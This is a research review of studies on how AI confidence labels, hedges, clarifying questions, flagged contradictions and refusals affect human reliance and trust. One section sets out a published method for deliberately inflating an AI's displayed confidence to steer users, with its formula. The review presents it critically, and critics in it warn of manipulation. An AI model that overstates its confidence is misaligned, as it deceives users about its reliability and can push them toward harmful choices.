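Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a hedge based on a weak signal "can do more harm than good". Their results suggest this but don't establish it. The suspected harm comes from false alarms, in which the model hedges a correct move. People accepted these moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. They also accepted the errors the model failed to hedge slightly more often, 62% against 56%, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. The researchers did not test either difference for significance.

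The model's hedges were nearly random in this test. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. On this harder set of moves, the stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, down from 0.648 on the full set. With a better signal, fewer than 32 wrong moves would presumably be accepted. Perfect targeting brought the number to 23, and hedging more of the errors might lower it further, since those hedges covered only half of them.

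The low share of right moves also makes these results less impressive. Someone who refused every move would make the right decision 64 times in 100. People managed about 42 with the original messages and about 56 with the description alone. They did better than refusing everything only with the hedges on errors (about 67) and the visible board (about 68). A Helper who refuses everything never finishes the puzzle, but the participants' choices had no effect on the game, so they did not face the delay that a refusal causes.

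### Labels that match and labels that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues compared confidence labels that matched the AI's accuracy with labels that were backwards in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had solved about a quarter of the puzzles.

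On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the suggestion, high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven the label was reversed, and on the remaining five it was always medium. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched. When they were reversed, it raised accuracy by 2 points, which may be due to chance.

Fregosi and colleagues call the two kinds of label calibrated and miscalibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination. The matching labels separate right suggestions from wrong ones perfectly, and the reversed labels are wrong in every case. Few real systems come near either extreme, so the 18-point difference is probably larger than anything a developer would gain by improving an existing confidence score. The experiment also had no condition without labels, so it can't show whether a moderately informative label is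 better than none.

Reversed labels made people more likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. When people had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the ratio of switching to keeping their answer was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with reversed ones. When people had a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, the ratio of keeping to switching rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so low confidence labels led people to ignore most of the good advice. Some of these differences may reflect the puzzles themselves, because each kind of label always appeared with the same puzzles in the same order.

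People rated the advice as slightly more useful when the confidence labels matched than when they were reversed (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), although nobody had told them that some labels were reversed. How confident the AI sounded made a much larger difference, with average ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. A developer guided by user ratings would therefore have a much stronger incentive to make labels confident than to make them informative.

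### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

Real models are more likely to be steadily overconfident than to have their labels reversed. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested steady overconfidence with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. People guessed the city, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, and people alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for the second and 80% for the third.

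In the first experiment, 126 people worked through ten practice photographs without feedback and then 30 more. Only about a quarter of those with an overconfident or underconfident AI noticed anything wrong, and their trust in it did not differ from that of people with a calibrated AI. But an overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and an underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice.

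During the practice round of the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, marked each answer, and reported overall accuracy at the end. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added to people's accuracy on the 30 photographs that followed.

| AI's average confidence | Gain without help | Gain with help |
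|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

About three quarters of the people who received help now recognized the miscalibration, but their accuracy hardly changed. With the overconfident AI, overreliance fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but underreliance rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. With the underconfident AI, neither rate changed significantly, although people could in principle have learned to accept more of its advice.

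People who knew the AI was overconfident lowered their opinion of it altogether, although in principle a user who knows about a steady 10-point error can read "80%" as 70%. Average trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, even though the predictions were exactly as accurate as before.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. The warning illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Li and colleagues also compared people across two experiments instead of randomly assigning them to receive help or not, so differences between the two samples may explain some of the change. A warning that gave the size of the error, such as "subtract about 10 points", might work better. On this evidence, though, recalibrating the scores before anyone sees them is much safer than explaining to users how the scores are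 wrong.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

A product can also prompt caution without hedging the answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 400 participants. The first was a disclaimer that urged people to check the answer. The second highlighted the words the model was least certain of. The third gave the reasoning that led to the model's answer but left out the answer, so people had to work out the last step.

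Participants answered two difficult logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They answered each question before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and earned a bonus for being right. The researchers mixed good and bad advice at random.

The interventions reduced overreliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general, so people also missed out on good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. The implicit answers helped people stick to their own judgment when it was better, but they took considerably longer. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice. People became more confident after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

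The weak result for highlighting is not very surprising, because token probabilities partly reflect phrasing and readers can't tell which highlighted words matter. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that highlighting can even backfire. They gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or a shade of red behind each word.

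The word-level display made people agree with the AI more often. The other two did not raise agreement, but made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw scores for each reasoning step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, apparently because they studied the diagram instead of checking the facts. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Each level of detail had a different graphic and method of estimating uncertainty, so the effects may come from the designs as much as from the amount of detail.

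The drop in checking is worrying because checking was probably what made the hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this kind of research and separates three steps that other papers often merge: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. Nearly all the studies it covers measure the last step, and few measure the first. A display can raise doubt without changing the decision, and most experiments could not show which step failed.

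Their review finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. They helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, though the evidence is limited. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer worked better than these findings would suggest, but it helped on only one of two tasks, and that task had just two questions.

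### How much doubt to express

Xu, Song and Lee varied how strongly a simulated language model hedged its advice. Their 156 participants used the model's help to play Codenames, a game in which players use one-word clues to guess words on a grid. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

If medium hedging works best at every level of accuracy, it can't be helping by telling people which advice to follow. It may make them think about a suggestion without dismissing it. Fregosi and colleagues' experiment showed a similar effect, as people seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion labeled "medium". But a guessing game rewards considering loosely related ideas. When the questions are about drug doses, sounding moderately doubtful about every answer would be a poor substitute for expressing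 doubt about the wrong ones.

Hedged answers can also lead people to check sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study in which six people decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to obscure trivia questions. Some answers opened with "I'm not sure", and every answer came with a source that either supported it or was unrelated. People opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the unhedged ones. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those it was unrelated to.

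The direction agrees with what Kim and colleagues' participants reported about their web searches, and here the researchers recorded actual clicks. The acceptance figures are less convincing. They imply that when people had not opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer if the source was unrelated but only about 62% if it matched. That would be strange behavior, and with six participants it may come from just one or two of them. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied this separately from whether the source matched, so rejecting an answer with an unrelated source was not always the right decision.

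### The case for overstating confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) question the assumption behind all of this, that an AI system should report its confidence honestly. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, they argue that if people give good advice too little weight, a system that exaggerates its confidence might bring them closer to the right decision than an honest one would.

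People chose between two answers in each of four areas: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, and a person's income bracket. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated (ECE of 0.074). People adjusted their answer only about half the time.

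From these data, the researchers trained a model of human behavior in two stages. The first predicts whether a person will respond to the advice at all, and the second predicts how far she will move. They then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If the AI's honest confidence in its choice is *c*, the displayed confidence is

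$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}},\qquad A=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is unchanged. A higher β raises the minimum confidence the AI shows, and α controls how quickly the displayed confidence grows. If both were 1, an honest 60% would appear as 80%, and an honest 90% as 96%. The best settings in the simulation raised the displayed confidence considerably.

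The distortion also improved real people's final accuracy, with gains on nearly all the tasks among new American participants. Among new British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with undistorted confidence. The gain across both countries was significant.

Fregosi and colleagues reply that such distortion may help in simple settings but is risky in demanding or high-stakes ones, where confident errors mislead people and underconfident advice goes unused. The danger is real, but their experiment is weak evidence against this method because its misleading labels reversed the order of confidence. The formula above preserves that order, so users can still see which answers are more doubtful.

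Li and colleagues' study of city photographs is a better test because its AI was overconfident but its confidence was not backwards. Overconfidence cut the benefit of the advice from 11.9 points to 7.2. Vodrahalli and colleagues probably found the opposite because their AI was much better than the people it advised. Its advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone, so nearly anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Li and colleagues' AI had a smaller advantage, at 70% against about 65% for people alone. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the gain also depended on the accuracy of the advice, falling from 3.1 points at 85% accuracy to 0.7 points at 75%.

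A general-purpose chatbot can't rely on such an advantage. A novice who sees an inflated "90%" may accept good advice, but an expert who sees it could abandon her own better answer. Li and colleagues add that a company could use the technique to steer people toward choices that harm them, and they ask whether regulators should forbid it even when the intentions are good. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They also studied people in a single session and didn't consider how users might adapt to an AI that exaggerates.

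If people undervalue a good system, a developer could address that more directly by reporting how often the system is right on a task and how often people are right without it. A novice could then see why she should usually follow the system's advice on paintings, and an expert could see that the comparison doesn't apply to her.

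## How questions, flagged conflicts and withheld answers affect users

People tend to check an assistant's answer less when it asks a question first. Visible contradictions in an answer make people less likely to accept it when it is wrong, but a display that only shows two assessments disagreeing may have no effect. People also dislike getting no answer, even compared with getting one they rate as less accurate.

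### Less checking after a clarifying question

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as buying earbuds, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each person worked through three of six scenarios. Every scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference the person had not yet stated. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could install it herself or hire someone.

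Half the participants received a recommendation straight away. The assistant first asked the other half about their preferences in two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed their answers. Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The requirements stayed on screen beside the recommendation, so people could find the errors by comparing the two.

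| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, flawed answers | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a flawed answer | 38% | 30% |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0–100) | 61 | 68 |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
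| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are significant except the one for naming the error. People who had answered questions also reviewed correct recommendations faster, so overlooking errors can't explain the whole time difference. Part of the difference may be harmless, because they had already thought about two of the three parts and could read those paragraphs more quickly.

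The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and flawed answers. The gap in acceptance between the two hardly changed, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the extra acceptance is what clarifying questions are meant to produce, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

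In the experiment, two thirds of the recommendations were flawed. If an assistant got 90 plans out of 100 right and people accepted good and flawed plans at the same rates as in the experiment, asking questions would lead them to accept about 14 more good plans and one more flawed one. That would be worthwhile if the flaw were a lock that arrives a week late, but perhaps not if it were a security deposit the tenant can't afford.

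General trust in the assistant, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who surveyed only trust would have missed the change in reliance. When asked directly, 81% agreed at least somewhat that the questions had made them trust the final answer more, but that item was about the answer, not the assistant as a whole.

### Errors close to the question

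The people who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in the part it had not asked about. In the smart lock scenario, the assistant might ask who would install the lock, then recommend one that suits the user's stated preference for self-installation but takes two weeks to arrive and so misses the deadline.

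People named 23% of the errors in the parts the assistant had asked about and 37% of the errors elsewhere, almost the same as the 38% named by people who got no questions. The drop in checking therefore seems to have been mostly in the parts the assistant asked about, although Zheng and colleagues did not test this last comparison separately.

Their main explanation draws on research into "grounding", the way people in a conversation use questions, replies and acknowledgments to establish that they understand each other well enough to move on. Once the assistant asks about installation and uses the reply, installation feels settled. But an assistant that understands who will install the lock may not have checked the delivery date. The survey answers fit this explanation, since people who got questions felt better understood and reported having fewer requirements to keep track of.

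The text of the recommendation may also have had an effect. A paragraph that reflects the reader's own choice looks tailored to her, so she may skim it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because answering a question always also changed the recommendation. Testing an assistant that took preferences from a saved profile without asking would help separate them.

At the end of the study, the researchers explained each error and asked whether people had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the error kept the flawed paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Some of these suspicions may be hindsight, but the result suggests that suspicion alone seldom leads people to correct an error. A warning that identifies the problem may therefore work much better than one that only raises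 doubt.

All the questions in this experiment were about preferences, and none pointed to an error. If an assistant says that a memo and a website give different dates and asks which to follow, the user has a specific reason to look at both documents, which could increase checking. But as with a question about preferences, once the user has chosen a date, she may assume that the rest of the timetable is settled too. Zheng and colleagues' results don't show which effect would be larger. They do suggest that the rule for when to ask is incomplete, because it includes the time a question takes but not the checks the user may skip afterwards.

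### Contradictions inside an answer

Users sometimes find contradictions on their own. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant, Theta, that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

The materials covered 12 questions, and three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share just under half.

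People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed with 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. The contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

The contradictions arose naturally when ChatGPT wrote the explanations, so the three questions involved may differ from the others in ways that also affected agreement. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would lead people to reject a right answer, which is the main risk of treating every contradiction as a warning.

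*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People agreed with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of inconsistent ones. The gap was larger, 87% to 57%, among those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines. People's prior beliefs about a system may affect how seriously they take its contradictions.

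An answer can also contradict the sources it cites. When Kim and colleagues added links to answers without explanations, agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, and agreement with right ones rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. Explanations raised agreement with both. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Forty-five participants wrote that they did not follow Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. But people clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one.

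Before this experiment, the researchers had watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. People who noticed a contradiction often asked follow-up questions. One participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant checked individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. Flagging a contradiction should encourage this kind of checking. Follow-up questions in general helped much less. When participants tried the tasks again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, they changed only 3 of 47 answers.

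### AI systems that disagree

A product can reveal contradictions by showing answers from several AI systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that had access to two. When the two disagreed, teams switched answers only 45% of the time, even if one of the systems was right. If a team was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The disagreement gave teams a reason to keep their own answer, even when it was wrong.

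*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of three or five AI advisors and found that disagreement among them could help or hurt people's decisions. With panels of three, people were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the panel's right one when the advisors agreed, and more likely to keep an answer that was already right when the advisors disagreed. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the majority but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

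*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing people several responses from one model had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable the system seemed. In interviews, people said that multiple responses let them compare answers, and some took the differences as a sign of broad knowledge. That inference makes sense for advice on a subjective matter, but it would be a mistake for a factual question such as the date of a conference.

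Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled test of visible disagreement in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. An AI system assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others saw all three. Each person judged 16 cars, and the photograph-only and specification-only assessments disagreed on half of them.

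Seeing the separate assessments raised people's acceptance of right verdicts from 70% to 75%, but lowered their rejection of wrong ones from 42% to 36%. The extra acceptance came from cars on which the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Ignoring disagreement therefore did no harm in this study, but treating agreement as proof was a mistake. In many real systems, errors are more likely when assessments disagree, so ignoring disagreement would do more harm. Participants couldn't have known that this system was different, so the result suggests that people may overlook disagreement in those systems too.

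The display also left people to work out what the disagreement meant. They saw one label for the photographs, another for the specifications and a third for the overall verdict. The overall verdict may have seemed to settle the disagreement. The panels of AI advisors gave no overall verdict, which may explain why disagreement had more effect there. Mishra and colleagues recommend showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and saying what it means for the system's reliability. They have not yet tested these recommendations.

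### Explaining why the system is unsure

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining the reasons for a system's uncertainty helps. Each of the 208 participants saw eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. They could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research. One group read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, another read an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), presents the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

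| Measure | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, how confident they were in their decisions, or how much they trusted the system, but both kinds of explanation led people to open fewer documents. The researchers planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit from explaining uncertainty.

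The uncertainty explanations did include conflicts. The method behind them picks out phrases in the claim and documents that agree or clash, then has the model describe how each pair affects its certainty. But the result can be confusing. In one example, the system judged, with 31% certainty, that it was false that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Its explanation cited as evidence against the claim a headline denying that a professor had said this. It then quoted only the second half of the same headline as support for the claim.

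Both documents rejected the claim, but the explanation presented part of a denial as a conflict between them. A reader who opened the documents would have found no disagreement. One participant described some of the explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

This experiment is therefore weak evidence against a plain note saying that two documents give different dates. People could also open the documents with one click, and 64% of people opened both for every claim. An explanation may matter more when the evidence is harder to reach. The drop in document use is still a concern, because people who read an explanation instead of the evidence rely on the explanation being accurate.

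### Removing or blurring doubtful facts

An assistant can also leave out low-confidence claims. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 IBM employees, who each read four AI-written biographies of little-known people. About 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

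One group saw the text with a marker in place of each wrong fact. Another group saw vaguer wording instead, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" for "moving to Paris in 1950".

| Version of the biography | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Right facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
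| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the system more when it removed or blurred factual errors than they did with any of the other three versions. These readers also judged statements more accurately than people who saw the errors highlighted, but their advantage over readers of the original text was not significant. How much people said they wanted to use the system did not differ significantly between versions.

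The higher trust was justified, because human annotators had marked the errors and the edited biographies contained almost no false statements. A real product would have to find the errors itself. Suppose a biography contains 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, and the system removes 70% of the wrong facts but also 20% of the right ones. About 20 facts would remain, four or five of them false, and the reader could not tell which from the text. The reader would probably trust this text more than the original and have less reason to check it.

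Blurring is also a poor way to handle contradictory documents. If a memo gives October 28 and a notice gives October 29, "late October" is true but useless to someone drawing up a timetable, and it hides the disagreement she needs to resolve.

### When the assistant declines to answer

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals directly with right and wrong answers. Each of the 599 American participants rated an AI system's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. One group saw only right and wrong answers. The others also saw two or four refusals, with or without a reason. The reason was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

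People were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers satisfied them more than refusals did, even though they recognized that these were less accurate than the right answers. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a five-point scale.

| Refusals among 18 responses | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

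Giving a reason for refusing helped significantly only when refusals were rare, and even then satisfaction stayed low. Whether the reason was missing or conflicting information made no difference. The refusals that cited conflicting information are the closest these experiments come to testing a flagged contradiction, but users weren't told which sources disagreed or what each one said.

The refusals did not significantly affect overall ratings of the system, which combined trust with qualities such as competence and usefulness. People also did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the system sometimes refused. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty were an exception, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

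Training a model on people's ratings of single responses would therefore reward it for guessing, but the overall ratings give a developer little reason to avoid an occasional refusal.

The participants had not asked the questions themselves and had no use for the answers, so a wrong answer did them no harm. People who need answers for their work may see refusals differently. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of an AI system that supports policy and development research and explains why it can't answer a question. One user described "I don't know" as half of the answer they were looking for. Another said they would use Google if the system kept saying it. The first user may have learned something from the system's failure to find evidence, but the second still needed an answer.

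### What a direct test would look like

None of the studies reviewed here gave people an assistant that stops, names a contradiction in their material and asks how to proceed. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Participants could draw up timetables from short sets of documents, some of which contradict each other, with random assignment to one of five versions of the assistant:

- it chooses one date and doesn't mention the conflict
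- it chooses a date and adds "I'm not sure"
- it chooses a date and names the conflict, with both sources
- it stops, names the conflict and asks which source to follow
- it asks about a preference, such as the layout, then chooses a date without mentioning the conflict

Comparing the second and third versions would show whether naming the problem works better than expressing general doubt. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether stopping has any effect beyond that of a note in the answer. The last version would help separate the effect of learning about a contradiction from the effect of being asked any question.

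Some sets of documents should contain no conflict, and the assistant should sometimes report one anyway, because prompts to check for conflicts cause such false alarms. Some timetables should contain an unrelated error, such as the wrong room. If people who have just settled the date miss that error more often, questions about contradictions have the same side effect that Zheng and colleagues found for questions about preferences.

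The main outcome should be whether the final timetable is correct. The researchers should also record which documents people open and how long the task takes, including time spent answering questions. They should measure trust separately, with a questionnaire.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two acceptance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly this many independent decisions:

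$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a difference as large as the one Zheng and colleagues found for flawed answers, 52% against 39%, *n* is about 226. The trial would need more decisions than that because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. If each participant saw four flawed timetables and the correlation between one person's decisions was 0.2, each version would need about 360 decisions, or 90 people. Five versions would need about 450 participants, which is fewer than Nahar and colleagues recruited. Detecting a smaller effect or correcting for several comparisons would require more.

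## How trust changes with repeated use

People can learn how much to trust an AI system's stated confidence, but mostly when they find out soon afterward whether its answers were right. Without that feedback, they may keep following a system that is always wrong. A few confidently wrong answers can make people cautious long after the errors have stopped.

Experiments that show people a single answer can't measure how trust changes with repeated use. Suppose two chatbots each write "I'm not sure" in one answer out of five, but one does so on its errors and the other at random. Someone who sees one answer from each has no reason to treat the hedges differently. After 50 answers, a user who knows which ones were right should take the first chatbot's hedges seriously and ignore the other's. Feedback can also affect trust more than the way a chatbot shows its confidence. When Warren and colleagues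 told people whether a chatbot's answer was right, the differences in trust between confidence formats disappeared.

### Five confidently wrong answers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet on the answers of a simulated question-answering system. Each person saw 60 questions, each with the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, then learned whether it was. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

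Normally, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The control group saw only normal answers. The other two groups saw ten normal answers, then five with misleading confidence, then 45 more normal ones. For one group, those five answers were wrong but had a confidence of 70% to 100%. For the other, they were right but had a confidence of 10% to 40%.

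Dhuliawala and colleagues call the normal answers calibrated, but their average confidence was only about 57%. The confidence levels did separate correct answers from incorrect ones very well. Someone who accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly. The control group judged 89% correctly, so they had learned to use nearly all the information in the confidence levels.

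People who saw the confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly. That 78% probably includes the five misleading answers, which would have fooled most people. In a comparison of each person's bets before and after the errors, the drop was 1.4 cents.

After the misleading answers, the control group gained 5.2 cents per question, the group shown confident errors gained 4.0, and the group shown right but unsure answers gained 4.2. Right but unsure answers lowered bets much less than confident errors did, but cost people almost as much money.

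The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Earned from question 19 on | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five confident errors, bets did not recover before the game ended, averaging 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents from then on. Late in the game, the people who had seen those five errors had recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones almost to the control group's level, but they still bet less on their judgments.

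This caution reduced their earnings, because someone who is right 90% of the time earns the most by betting the maximum. It was also understandable, since nobody had told them that the confident errors had stopped.

The mistrust spread to other subjects. When the system answered both trivia and mathematics questions but was confidently wrong about only one kind, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other.

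A bet is an action, so these results concern reliance more than trust as a questionnaire would measure it. People could also bet the full 10 cents that an answer was wrong, so a low bet meant that they doubted their own reading of the confidence score, which isn't quite the same as doubting the system. The game took less than seven minutes on average, whereas a chatbot user may come back a week later having forgotten its errors, or may not come back at all.

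### Learning to correct a biased score

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can get used to a steady bias, whereas the betting game tested sudden errors. In each of 50 rounds, the 200 participants watched colored dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which color had more dots, with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The AI was right half the time. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant.

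| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers but still accepted 92% of its right ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people judged no more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

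Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI displays confidence *c*, the person gives it a chance *v* of being right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is her sensitivity to the displayed confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the displayed confidence at face value. People began with a *b* of about 0.6, so they read a displayed 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 over the 50 rounds and *w* rose to about 2.8. They would have read a displayed 60% as roughly a 70% chance at the start and a 32% chance at the end.

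After each round, baseline trust changes in proportion to the person's surprise:

$$b_{\text{new}}=b+\alpha\,(g-v)$$

The outcome *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a learning rate. Suppose a user thinks an answer has an 86% chance of being right, but it is wrong. The average learning rate after errors by the overconfident AI was 0.46, so *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.86, or about 0.4. If *b* started at 0.6, the user would then read a displayed 50% as 55% instead of 65%. The change affects how they read every later answer, which may help explain why mistrust spread between mathematics and trivia in the betting game. The learning rate after right answers was 0.29, so trust in an overconfident AI fell faster than it rose.

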